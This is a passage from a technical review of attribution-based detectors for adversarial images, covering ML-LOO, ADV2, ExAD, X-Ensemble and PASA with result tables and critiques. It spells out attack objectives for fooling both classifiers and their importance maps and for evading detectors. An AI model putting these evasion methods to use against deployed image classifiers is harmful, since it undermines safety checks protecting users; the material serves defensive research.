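The defender learns b and the weights wₙ from 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images. This loses an advantage of the simple version, whose threshold the defender could set using clean images alone.

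Hidden neurons help because their outputs don't pass through the softmax function, which flattens differences at high confidence. In the six-pixel example, the IQR of the changes in the lead itself is 2, however large the lead is. But it is also 2 for the clean image, so avoiding the softmax is not enough to tell the two images apart. The regression has to find neurons whose spread differs between clean and adversarial images.

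### Detection rates

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on six attacks, including JSMA, which greedily picks a small number of pixels to change, and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels that the network returns. DenseNet is another deep network for images. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the true positive rate (TPR) when the detector flags 1% of clean images.

| Data and network | C&W | PGD | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Boundary |
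|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000, 98% | 1.000, 99% | 1.000, 99% | 1.000, 99% | 1.000, 100% | 1.000, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995, 86% | 0.999, 96% | 0.997, 82% | 0.981, 46% | 0.994, 89% | 0.997, 92% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977, 33% | 0.997, 99% | 1.000, 99% | 0.964, 12% | 0.976, 24% | 0.980, 31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967, 33% | 0.999, 94% | 1.000, 99% | 0.964, 42% | 0.970, 41% | 0.972, 49% |
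| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958, 7% | 0.971, 21% | 0.974, 31% | 0.958, 7% | 0.971, 21% | 0.974, 31% |

The AUCs are all high, but many of the TPRs are low. For C&W on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the AUC is 0.958 but the TPR is only 7%. If 100 of every 10,000 images were adversarial, that detector would catch 7 of them and wrongly flag 99 clean images. Raising the false positive rate (FPR) from 1% to 10% would increase the TPR to 88%, but the detector would then flag 990 clean images.

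The bottom row also probably contains a copying error. Its results for C&W, PGD and FGSM are repeated exactly under JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary, as are those of the three rival detectors in the same comparison, so at least some of the CIFAR-100 DenseNet figures must be wrong.

A detector with a higher AUC can still catch fewer attacks at a low FPR. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a network's internal features for an image lie from those typical of each class. Against C&W on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUC was 0.966, below ML-LOO's 0.977, but at a 1% FPR it caught 48% of the attacks, while ML-LOO caught 33%.

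### Attacks that differ from the training examples

In those tests, Yang and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack. They also trained it on one kind of attack and tested it on others, using the CIFAR-10 ResNet. "Mixed" means that C&W's confidence setting or PGD's size limit varied randomly from image to image.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
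| C&W | Boundary | 0.994 | 82% |
| C&W | DeepFool | 0.992 | 72% |
| C&W | JSMA | 0.984 | 45% |
| C&W | PGD, mixed | 0.879 | 21% |
| C&W | FGSM | 0.796 | 4% |
| C&W, mixed | C&W, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% |
| C&W, mixed | C&W, mixed | 0.840 | 25% |
| C&W, mixed | C&W, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% |
| PGD, mixed | PGD, high confidence | 0.996 | 89% |
| PGD, mixed | PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 60% |
| PGD, mixed | PGD, low confidence | 0.767 | 9% |

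The detector trained on C&W worked well against DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, which also minimize the L2 change. Its TPR on FGSM was only 4%, compared with 82% after training on FGSM itself. The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors trained on C&W can catch unknown attacks.

When trained on a mixture of attacks, ML-LOO caught high-confidence ones most easily and low-confidence ones least easily, which reverses the weakness of the single-layer version. This may be because one set of weights cannot suit both. ML-LOO still did better than its three rivals, whose AUCs on mixed C&W attacks were between 0.62 and 0.65. But an attacker might evade the detector without defeating the idea behind it, by choosing a confidence level that the training examples represent poorly.

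### An attacker who knows the detector

The first version of the paper had no test against an informed attacker. The version that Yang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2020 adds one, on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The attacker looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂ + c₁·L_C&W(x′) + c₂·L_det(x′)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network towards a wrong label, and the third penalises a suspicious spread:

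L_det(x′) = max(Σₙ wₙ·SDₙ(x′) − τ, 0)

Here SDₙ is the standard deviation of the scores for neuron n, and τ is the detector's threshold at a 5% FPR. The attacker raises c₂ until the image passes the detector, searching for the best c₁ at each step. The attack does not limit the size of the change.

| Detector | Fooled the network | Passed the detector | Did both | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
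| None | 100% | n/a | 100% | 0.31 |
| Output layer only, standard deviation | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| ML-LOO, standard deviation | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO, IQR | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The attacker beat the single-layer detector on 93% of images, with changes 39% larger than those needed with no detector. Adding the hidden layers made the detector much harder to beat. The attack then failed on 64% of images, and the successful changes were over three times as large as those with no detector.

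That 64% probably overstates the protection. An attacker with no cap on the change could replace the image with an ordinary photograph of something else, which would get a different label and pass a detector with a 5% FPR about 95% of the time. The 36% success rate therefore suggests that the optimiser got stuck. The attack also used the wrong measure of spread, the standard deviation, because Yang and colleagues regarded the IQR as impossible to differentiate. But the IQR is the difference between two of the scores, and an attacker can usually calculate gradients for both.

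The loss L_C&W may be another problem. As printed, it penalises the true label's logit whenever that logit is above zero, whereas the usual version penalises its lead over the highest other logit. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used the printed version, the attack was pushing the true label's logit down to zero, which misclassification doesn't require.

The larger changes were not necessarily visible either. An L2 distance of 1.07, spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, shifts each by about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the usual L∞ limit of about 0.03.

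### Whether adversarial maps are concentrated or spread out

These findings seem to contradict Jha and colleagues, who hold that a few high-scoring features produce the false label, especially in attacks that work in the physical world. In *PASA*, Bhusal and colleagues report a result closer to Yang's, finding that positive integrated gradients (IG) scores cover more pixels in adversarial images than in clean ones.

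The attribution method cannot be the whole explanation, because Jha's and Bhusal's teams both used IG. The choice of attack cannot fully explain it either, because all three teams tested FGSM, PGD and C&W. The datasets also overlap, since Yang's and Jha's teams both used MNIST, and Jha's and Bhusal's both used ImageNet.

The statistic explains more. Concentration concerns how much of the total the top features hold, whereas the IQR measures the gap between two points in the middle of the ranking. The two can vary independently, as four sets of six scores show:

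| Scores | Share held by the top feature | IQR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.15 for all six | 17% | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 0.3 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 0.03 |

The most concentrated map and the most even one both have an IQR of zero. The last two maps have the same shape, but one has ten times the IQR because its scores are ten times as large. Yang and colleagues may therefore have found mainly that adversarial scores are larger, which can be true even when a few features dominate.

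The IQR also ignores the highest quarter of the scores. The 50 × 50 baseball patch in Jha and colleagues' tests covered about 3% of the image, so it could have nearly all the importance without widening the IQR. Yang and colleagues did not test patches. Their closest test was JSMA, which changes few pixels and was the hardest attack to detect on both CIFAR-10 networks at a 1% FPR.

### Thresholds that point in opposite directions

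The direction of the difference can change even when the statistic stays the same. In their *SoK* survey, Bhusal and colleagues separated clean images from PGD attacks using hand-set thresholds on the MAD and a "coefficient of IQR", apparently the IQR relative to the size of the scores. Precision is the share of flagged images that were adversarial.

| Data | Rule for flagging an image | Precision | TPR |
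|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAD above 0.011 | 82.89% | 82.36% |
| MNIST | Coefficient of IQR below 0.925 | 99.38% | 93.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAD below 0.75 | 99.63% | 93.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coefficient of IQR below 0.5 | 90.12% | 82.85% |

A high MAD is suspicious on MNIST, but a low one is suspicious on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 rule is the reverse of what Yang and colleagues saw on the same dataset, where C&W images tended to have a higher MAD than clean ones. The network's confidence could explain this reversal. C&W at its lowest confidence setting stops just past the decision boundary, where importance scores are large, while PGD often continues until the network assigns the wrong label with high confidence and the scores shrink. If so, a detector that flags only wide spreads or only narrow ones misses one of the two attacks. Even if it flags both extremes, an attacker can still aim for a spread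 in between.

The survey concludes that each dataset needs its own statistic and threshold, and that the approach does not suit ImageNet or attacks with mixed confidence levels. One of the two security experts interviewed for the survey also warned that an adaptive attack could shape the distribution of scores.

The *PASA* paper includes a larger test. As a baseline for their own noise-based detector, Bhusal and colleagues built U-LOO, a version of ML-LOO that computes the interquartile range of integrated gradients scores and sets its threshold from clean images alone. They tested it on 14 combinations of attack and attack strength.

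| Data and network | Average AUC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.40–0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.49–0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.53–0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.57–0.73 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.11–0.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.15–0.75 |

On the CIFAR-10 VGG network, U-LOO was no better than guessing. On ImageNet, its AUC for C&W on MobileNet was 0.11, which means that the clean image had the wider spread in 89% of pairs. Reversing the rule would raise that AUC to 0.89, but it would also lower the AUCs for FGSM and PGD from mostly around 0.6 to about 0.4.

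These results count against U-LOO's simple rule, but they do not test the full ML-LOO. U-LOO leaves out the hidden layers, which Yang and colleagues added because the output layer alone was not enough. It also has no logistic regression, and its training includes no attacks. It replaces LOO with IG, although Yang and colleagues found that LOO worked better. Bhusal and colleagues chose the simple version for a fair comparison with detectors that learn only from clean images, and they chose IG because their own detector uses it.

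The switch to IG may matter a lot, because IG averages the gradient over the whole path from the baseline and so depends less on where the path ends. In the six-pixel example, cutting the lead from 4 to 0.2 made the LOO spread about 11 times as wide. If the two labels tie at the baseline, the same cut only doubles the IG score of a pixel with a given effect on the lead. IG would then be a poor way to detect that an image is near a boundary, which fits the survey's finding that IG scores did not separate clean from adversarial images.

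Yang and colleagues reported that the interquartile range of integrated gradients scores was competitive against FGSM, C&W and JSMA on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Bhusal and colleagues, using their own CIFAR-10 ResNet, obtained AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60 for FGSM and C&W. The networks and attack settings differed, so a defender cannot assume that a spread measured on one system will reappear on another.

### Planting the false evidence twice

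Tampering with groups of features can also narrow the spread. Suppose six features form two groups of three, and a network gives the false label a probability of 1 if either group is complete and 0 otherwise.

| What the attacker plants | LOO scores | IQR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete group | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Flagged |
| Both complete groups | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Passes |

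When the attacker alters only one group of features, deleting any of them removes the false label. Once the second group is also altered, no single deletion has any effect, because one group always remains complete. Every feature's importance score is then zero, even though the attacker has altered twice as many features.

This argument relies on a toy model, and redundant evidence was not deliberately planted in any of the experiments on ML-LOO. The high-confidence attack comes closest to testing it, since that attack also gives the false label more support than it needs. The output-layer detector failed against this attack.

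Using scores from hidden layers might defend against the simplest form of this attack. A neuron that responds to only one of the groups would still have scores of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and ML-LOO could detect their wide spread. That works only if such neurons behave differently on clean images. A clean photograph may also contain several independent signs of its true label, each with its own neuron, and the detector would have to distinguish this natural redundancy from the attacker's.

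## ADV2, an attack on a classifier and its importance map together

The informed attack on ML-LOO had to control only one statistic of the importance scores. ADV2 is designed to give an image both a false label and an importance map that the attacker chooses. Attribution-based detectors rely on this being difficult.

### Changing the map and keeping the label

Researchers first learned to manipulate the importance map alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that alter its map as much as possible without changing the label the network assigns. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

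Tests on 512 ImageNet photographs compared gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and a related method, and IG was the hardest to attack. Random noise changed the maps much less than deliberate attacks did. Even so, noise that shifted each colour value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. A detector that looks for unusual maps might therefore raise a false alarm over a grainy photograph.

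Importance maps are this fragile partly because of how image networks work. Most consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, the output of such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. A small ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂), for example:

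| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) |

The output rises by 1%, but all the importance moves from x₁ to x₂. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used this geometry to make importance maps resemble a chosen picture while keeping the output almost constant. One target picture showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

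Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the input change that most disturbs the importance map with the one that most disturbs the prediction. The two are the same in a one-layer network, but they can point in very different directions in deeper networks. An attacker may therefore be able to change the label and the map separately.

### One objective with two terms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, gave the attacker both tasks. ADV2 searches for an image x that minimises

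−log f_c(x) + λ‖g(x) − m‖₂², subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original image, f_c(x) is the probability of the false label c, g(x) is the importance map, and m is the map that the attacker wants. The first term moves the network's output towards the false label, the second moves the importance map towards m, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is 0, the attack is ordinary PGD. The attacker needs full access to both the network and the attribution method.

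The second term is hard to optimise in a ReLU network. To improve the map, the attacker has to know how it responds to a small change in each pixel. For a gradient map, that means taking the gradient of a gradient, which is zero inside each linear piece. In the example above, raising x₂ slightly from (1.00, 0.90) has no effect on the map, so the gradient gives the optimiser no indication that raising x₂ past 1.00 would transform it. The softmax function adds some curvature, but this fades as the network's confidence approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by replacing the sharp corner of each ReLU with a smooth curve when calculating the attack.

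### How closely the maps matched

They tested ADV2 on two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each. They attacked four attribution methods:

- plain gradients
- CAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer
- MASK, which searches for a small region that sharply lowers the prediction's probability when noise replaces it
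- RTS, a separate network that learns to predict the map in one pass

ADV2 produced the chosen false label on 96–100% of images, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. Average distances between the attacked and clean maps were also more than 60% lower than under PGD. With CAM on ResNet, the average difference per pixel was 0.05 for ADV2, compared with 0.22 for PGD. The reduction was smallest with plain gradients, from 0.10 to 0.04.

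Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient maps are harder to preserve because the attack uses gradients to change the label. Another possible reason is that PGD disturbed these maps least, so ADV2 had less room to improve on PGD. For IG, they derive a bound from completeness that relates the change in the map to the change in the prediction, but the bound may be too loose to rule out an attack.

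Another measure was overlap, the area that two maps both highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. Overlap with the clean map averaged more than 0.5 for every method and more than 0.9 for RTS. A threshold of 0.5 is standard in object detection and fairly lenient. If two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that a third of each lies outside the other. A trained detector might pick up a difference of that size even if a person did not.

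None of the detectors in these tests examined importance maps. The closest to doing so was feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for instance by smoothing it, and checks whether the prediction changes. Depending on the settings, it caught 75–99% of ADV2 images made against MASK and RTS. When the attacker added a third goal, evading feature squeezing, the detector caught only 3–52%, and the maps hardly changed.

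The attack also worked on a classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into seven types. Overlap there was above 0.62 for all four methods, so a doctor who checked the maps might not have noticed anything wrong.

### The prediction-interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues attribute ADV2's success to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that a map explains only part of what determines the label. To test this, they paired a random false label with a random target map, which was a rectangle or circle placed anywhere on the image. ADV2 still produced the false label on 99–100% of images. The table shows how far the resulting maps on ResNet were from the clean map and from the random target.

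| Method | Average difference from clean map | Average difference from random target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

CAM maps came very close to the arbitrary shape, while gradient maps moved only partway toward it. Another test used the map of a photograph from a different class as the target, so that the network gave the image one label while the map resembled another class. The attack produced the false label every time.

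These tests are good evidence that an attacker can control the label and the map separately, but they don't establish that the maps are inaccurate. In a linear model, the gradient fully describes how the output responds to each feature, yet it is the same for every input, so an attacker can change the label without changing the map. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that in their own attack, the map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at the altered image, and the fragility lies in the network. A more accurate attribution method would therefore not necessarily prevent these attacks.

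Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, identify another way to change a network's gradients without changing its predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give the first label a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 103 and 101. Someone who controls the network could therefore add 50x₁ to every logit, where x₁ is the value of one pixel. The predictions would stay the same on every image, but the gradient of every logit with respect to x₁ would rise by 50, making that pixel look decisive.

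This manipulation requires access to the network's weights, whereas ADV2 changes only the input. A defender can avoid the manipulation by taking gradients of the probabilities instead of the logits. In an example from *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), altering the network made its logit heatmaps highlight the upper left corner but left its probability heatmaps unchanged. Using gradients of the probabilities would not stop ADV2, which attacked those gradients.

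### A detector accepts many maps

ADV2 is designed to match one particular map, but an attacker only needs a map that passes the detector's threshold. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% accepts the maps of 99% of clean images. The attacker can therefore replace the map term in ADV2's objective with a penalty that is zero once the image passes, as Yang and colleagues did against ML-LOO. Bhusal and colleagues adapted ADV2's objective to attack their noise-based detector, PASA.

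Copying the clean image's map may even be the wrong goal. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a map looks normal for the label the network assigned. If an attacker makes the network classify a dog as a cat, keeping the dog's map could reveal the attack, and the map of a real cat would be a better target.

To evade a detector that masks the most important pixels, an attacker only has to direct the mask away from the altered pixels. Vardhan and colleagues mention earlier work on adversarial patches that changed the label without appearing important. They expect their detector to catch such patches because the rest of the map would still look abnormal for the false label, but they did not test this.

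### Defending with several attribution methods

An obvious defence is to use several attribution methods, so that an image has to fool them all. This helps only if images that produce a normal-looking map under one method tend to produce an abnormal one under another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet. In the table, each column is an attack, and each row gives the average difference from the clean map under one attribution method.

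| Map examined | PGD, aimed at no map | Attack on gradients | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The paper concludes that the attacks transfer poorly from one attribution method to another. The clearest case is the attack on MASK, which made the RTS map far more abnormal than PGD did. But attacking CAM also brought the MASK and RTS maps 36% and 41% closer to the clean ones than PGD did, so the methods are not fully independent. The paper also warns that an attacker could add a term to the objective for every method in use.

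X-Ensemble (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*) is one such detector. It uses five neural networks to spot attacks, four trained on maps from different attribution methods and one on the image itself, and combines their outputs with a random forest, a large set of decision trees. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.98–1.00 against attackers who had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. The maps added little against FGSM and PGD, where the image-only network already scored 0.98–1.00, but they raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.98 against DeepFool. When attackers had to prepare their images on a substitute classifier, X-Ensemble's AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.99.

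X-Ensemble's test with informed attackers was weak. Wang and colleagues made images that fooled one of the detector's five networks and checked whether they also fooled the whole detector. Between 26% and 45% did. Only about 10% of those also fooled the classifier, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that fooling both is very hard. But the attack apparently targeted only the detector, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well an attack designed to fool both would work.

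Wang's team also relied on random forests having no gradients for an attacker to follow. The attacker may not need gradients, because the forest would probably accept an image that all five networks accept. Wang's team could not use their approach to attack one of the four attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Vardhan's team later attacked LRP by smoothing the ReLUs.

### ExAD and the attempt to fool five methods

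ExAD uses five attribution methods, with a separate detector for each combination of method and label. It flags an image if any detector for the predicted label classifies its map as abnormal. Vardhan and colleagues considered plain gradients as a sixth method but dropped them for poor performance. Against attackers unaware of the defence, ExAD detected 98–100% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of at most about 1%. Two of the six attacks were unusually easy to spot on CIFAR-10 because they changed pixels by up to 0.3, about ten times the usual limit.

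They then simulated an attacker who knew the whole system but targeted one attribution method at a time. The attacker started with an ordinary adversarial image and altered it so that its importance map looked more like that of a real image from the wrongly predicted class. ExAD still caught 88.6–99.7% of these images, depending on the method targeted.

That result depends on the methods failing separately, and they did not all do so. An attack on LRP cut the detection rate of the guided backpropagation detector to 18%, although the attacker had not targeted that method. The five methods fell into two families:

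- LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, which all pass scores backwards through the network under special rules
- IG and gradient × input, which multiply gradients by feature values or by their distance from a baseline

Attacks transferred well between methods in the same family but poorly between families, so five methods gave roughly as much protection as two. Similarly, six malware features that come from one software library present an attacker with only one obstacle.

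Vardhan and colleagues tried to fool all five methods at once in two ways, and neither worked. Using one target map for every method had little effect on the methods in the other family. When they gave each method its own target, the maps barely moved towards their targets and the graphics card often ran out of memory. They attribute part of the difficulty to the methods needing different optimisation settings.

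This is weak evidence that the ensemble is secure, because an attacker with a better optimiser or a larger graphics card might break it. A simpler attack would target one method from each family, but the paper does not report one. Even attacks on a single method might succeed with retries, as Carlini's did against AmI. When the attacker targeted pattern attribution, 11.4% of attempts passed. At that rate, half of all images would pass within six attempts if each attempt were independent. Some images are probably harder than others, so many could need more attempts.

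Another defense is to combine the importance maps from several methods. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) gives an example in which an attack on guided backpropagation had little effect on the average of three other methods' maps. An attacker who knew about the averaging could optimize against the averaged map instead.

### Training the attribution method against the attack

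Zhang and colleagues also tried adversarial training of the attribution method RTS. They trained it on ADV2 images and rewarded it for producing different maps for a clean image and its attacked version. Afterwards, ADV2 could no longer produce maps that looked like those of clean images, and the maps of clean images hardly changed.

The paper does not report how many attacks a detector using these maps would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The retrained RTS also reacted more strongly to random noise. This is useful when the noise changes the label, as it did in the examples shown, but harmless noise might also cause alarms. A defender can train RTS to resist an attack because it is a network with its own weights. Gradients and leave-one-out scores have no separate weights, so the defender would have to retrain the classifier.

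In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) stabilise any attribution method without retraining. They add noise to many copies of an input and estimate each feature's median score, so a jump in the gradient at a single point has less influence. They report that this helps against attacks that change the label while preserving the map, and against adaptive attacks on explanations.

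### Attacks with less access to the model

ADV2 needed full access to the model and a separate optimisation for each image, but later attacks relaxed these requirements. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that fools classifiers and their CAM maps without using the target's gradients. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) presents an attack on a whole category of images, with an average success rate of 74% in fooling the classifier. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) presents a method that searches for a single change that deceives both the classifier and the attribution method across many images. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) extends joint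 attacks to vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

eXIAA requires even less, but it changes only the map. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume that the attacker can see only the model's predictions and importance maps. The attacker finds the label that the model considers second most likely, takes an image that clearly has that label, and faintly blends its most important pixels into the original. This takes one step and usually changes the model's confidence by less than 5 percentage points.

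Pesce and colleagues compared eXIAA with random noise of matching strength. The table gives results for DeepLIFT SHAP, another attribution method, at the weakest blending strength. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%.

| Network | Share of important pixels blended in | eXIAA | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
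| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B16 (vision transformer) | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B16 (vision transformer) | 80% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

eXIAA did much better than noise on the vision transformer. On ResNet-18, noise changed the map more than eXIAA did at every blending strength when eXIAA used only 1% or 5% of the important pixels, the settings where changes are hardest to see. eXIAA also selects pixels using the same attribution method it targets, so its results don't show whether one image could fool several methods.

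eXIAA keeps the correct label, so it can't get a false one past a detector, but it could cause false alarms on images that the network classifies correctly. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that ExAD would flag images whose maps had become abnormal in this way. They consider this useful if the defender wants to catch any tampering, but a false positive if the application is supposed to tolerate small changes.

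## PASA and the comparison of importance maps under noise

ADV2 can give an image a false label and a normal-looking importance map, but adding noise to the image might still change the map abnormally. PASA, a detector from Bhusal and colleagues, tests for this by adding random noise to an input and measuring how much the classifier's logits and the integrated gradients (IG) map change.

### Two measurements of one noisy copy

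Let Z(x) be the logits for an input x, and let x̃ be a copy of x with Gaussian noise added. PASA sums the absolute changes in the logits and in the importance scores:

prediction sensitivity = ‖Z(x̃) − Z(x)‖₁

attribution sensitivity = ‖IG(x̃) − IG(x)‖₁

The defender makes both measurements on 5,000 clean training images and chooses thresholds that give a preset false positive rate (FPR) on other clean images.

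The paper states the decision rule in two conflicting ways. In the description of the method, the detector flags an input if either measurement fails its threshold, but in the evaluation it accepts an input if either one passes. If each threshold alone flags 5% of clean images, the first rule gives an FPR between 5% and 10%. The second rule flags only inputs that fail both tests, which keeps the FPR at 5% or below but means an attacker has to pass only one.

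Bhusal and colleagues also derive that, in a one-layer network, the map changes in proportion to the output. But the proportion depends on the noise, so measuring the map as well can reveal effects that cancel out in the logits. In a linear model with two features of weight 1, for example, noise of +0.1 on one feature and −0.1 on the other leaves the output unchanged but changes the importance scores by 0.2 in total.

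PASA could not work on a linear model, because it relies on the network responding to noise differently at different inputs. In a linear model, noise ηᵢ on feature i changes that feature's IG score by wᵢηᵢ whatever the input, so the scores of clean and adversarial inputs would change identically.

### A threshold that reverses between datasets

On MNIST, clean images changed less under noise than adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, clean images changed more, so a small change is the sign of a possible attack. Bhusal and colleagues argue that this is because clean digits lie in a stable region and attacks push them out of it, whereas clean photographs lie close to decision boundaries and attacks move them far away.

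However, the amount of noise also differed, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixel range on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 noise changes an image by an L2 distance of about 8, roughly three times that of the PGD attacks in the paper's adaptive tests. Adding slight noise tests how steeply the output changes near an image, but heavy noise destroys much of the image. The reversal may therefore be partly due to the amount of noise rather than the data.

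Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images, but they chose the noise level that worked best on a set that included adversarial images. A defender also has to know whether a large or a small reaction to noise is suspicious, and cannot learn this from clean images alone.

### Results against attackers unaware of PASA

The table shows PASA's average AUC over the same 14 attack settings used for U-LOO, the simplified version of ML-LOO. It also gives PASA's lowest result and the best average among four rival detectors, including U-LOO. MagNet checks how well a network trained on clean images can reconstruct the input, and TWS measures how noise changes the predicted probabilities.

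| Data and network | PASA, average | PASA, lowest | Best rival, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.55 | MagNet, 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.63 | MagNet, 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.75 | MagNet, 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 | MagNet, 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.51 | TWS, 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.37 | U-LOO, 0.47 |

PASA did best on ImageNet relative to its rivals. Neither measurement worked well alone there, but combining them helped considerably. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, attribution sensitivity alone did almost as well as the full detector.

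The averages include changes of up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range of each colour value. At the more usual limit of 8/255, PASA missed most attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The true positive rates (TPRs) below are for a 5% FPR.

| Attack | AUC at 8/255 | TPR at 8/255 | AUC at 64/255 | TPR at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.87 | 22.9% | 0.98 | 100% |
| PGD | 0.83 | 25.2% | 0.98 | 100% |
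| BIM | 0.75 | 10.9% | 0.97 | 94.4% |

PASA also detected attacks on a network traffic classifier with AUCs of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.63–0.76 for U-LOO. The simulated attackers changed the classifier's input features directly, and Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic might not be able to produce the altered values.

### Attacking the map, the logits and both

Bhusal and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of PASA. Starting from a clean image x, the attacker looks for an image x\* that minimises

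prediction loss + c·‖IG(x\*) − IG(x)‖₂ + ‖Z(x\*) − Z(x)‖₂

This attack adapts ADV2's objective by using the clean image's importance map as the target and adding a term that keeps the logits close to their clean values. The tests used 1,000 images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit.

| Attack | AUC | Seconds per image | Average L2 change |
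|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, unaware of PASA | 0.98 | 0.065 | 2.6 |
| Also matches the map | 0.75 | 26.21 | 2.8 |
| Also matches the logits | 0.76 | 0.32 | 2.7 |
| Also matches both | 0.69 | 28.33 | 2.7 |

All four attacks fooled the classifier every time. The importance maps of the attacked inputs overlapped the clean ones by only 43% on average, which Bhusal and colleagues take as evidence that PASA still has a difference to detect. But PASA measures how much a map changes when noise is added to the input, not how much it overlaps with a clean map, and none of these attacks was designed to control that change.

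An attack aimed more directly at PASA would add noise to x\* at every step and penalise reactions that PASA's thresholds would flag. The attacker can't predict the defender's exact noise, but can average over several draws. Both of PASA's measurements have gradients, so the attacker could optimise against them directly. The AUC of 0.69 is therefore an upper estimate of how well PASA would do against a fully informed attacker.

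Even an attack that ignored PASA did better than that. PASA's AUC was 0.59 against PGD with an L2 limit of 64/255 (about 0.25). Changes of about this size can fool an undefended network, since the average L2 change was 0.31 when Yang and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 ResNet without a detector. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that IG may not capture such subtle changes. The four rival detectors had lower AUCs, of 0.38–0.55.

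### Whether a slower attack is protection

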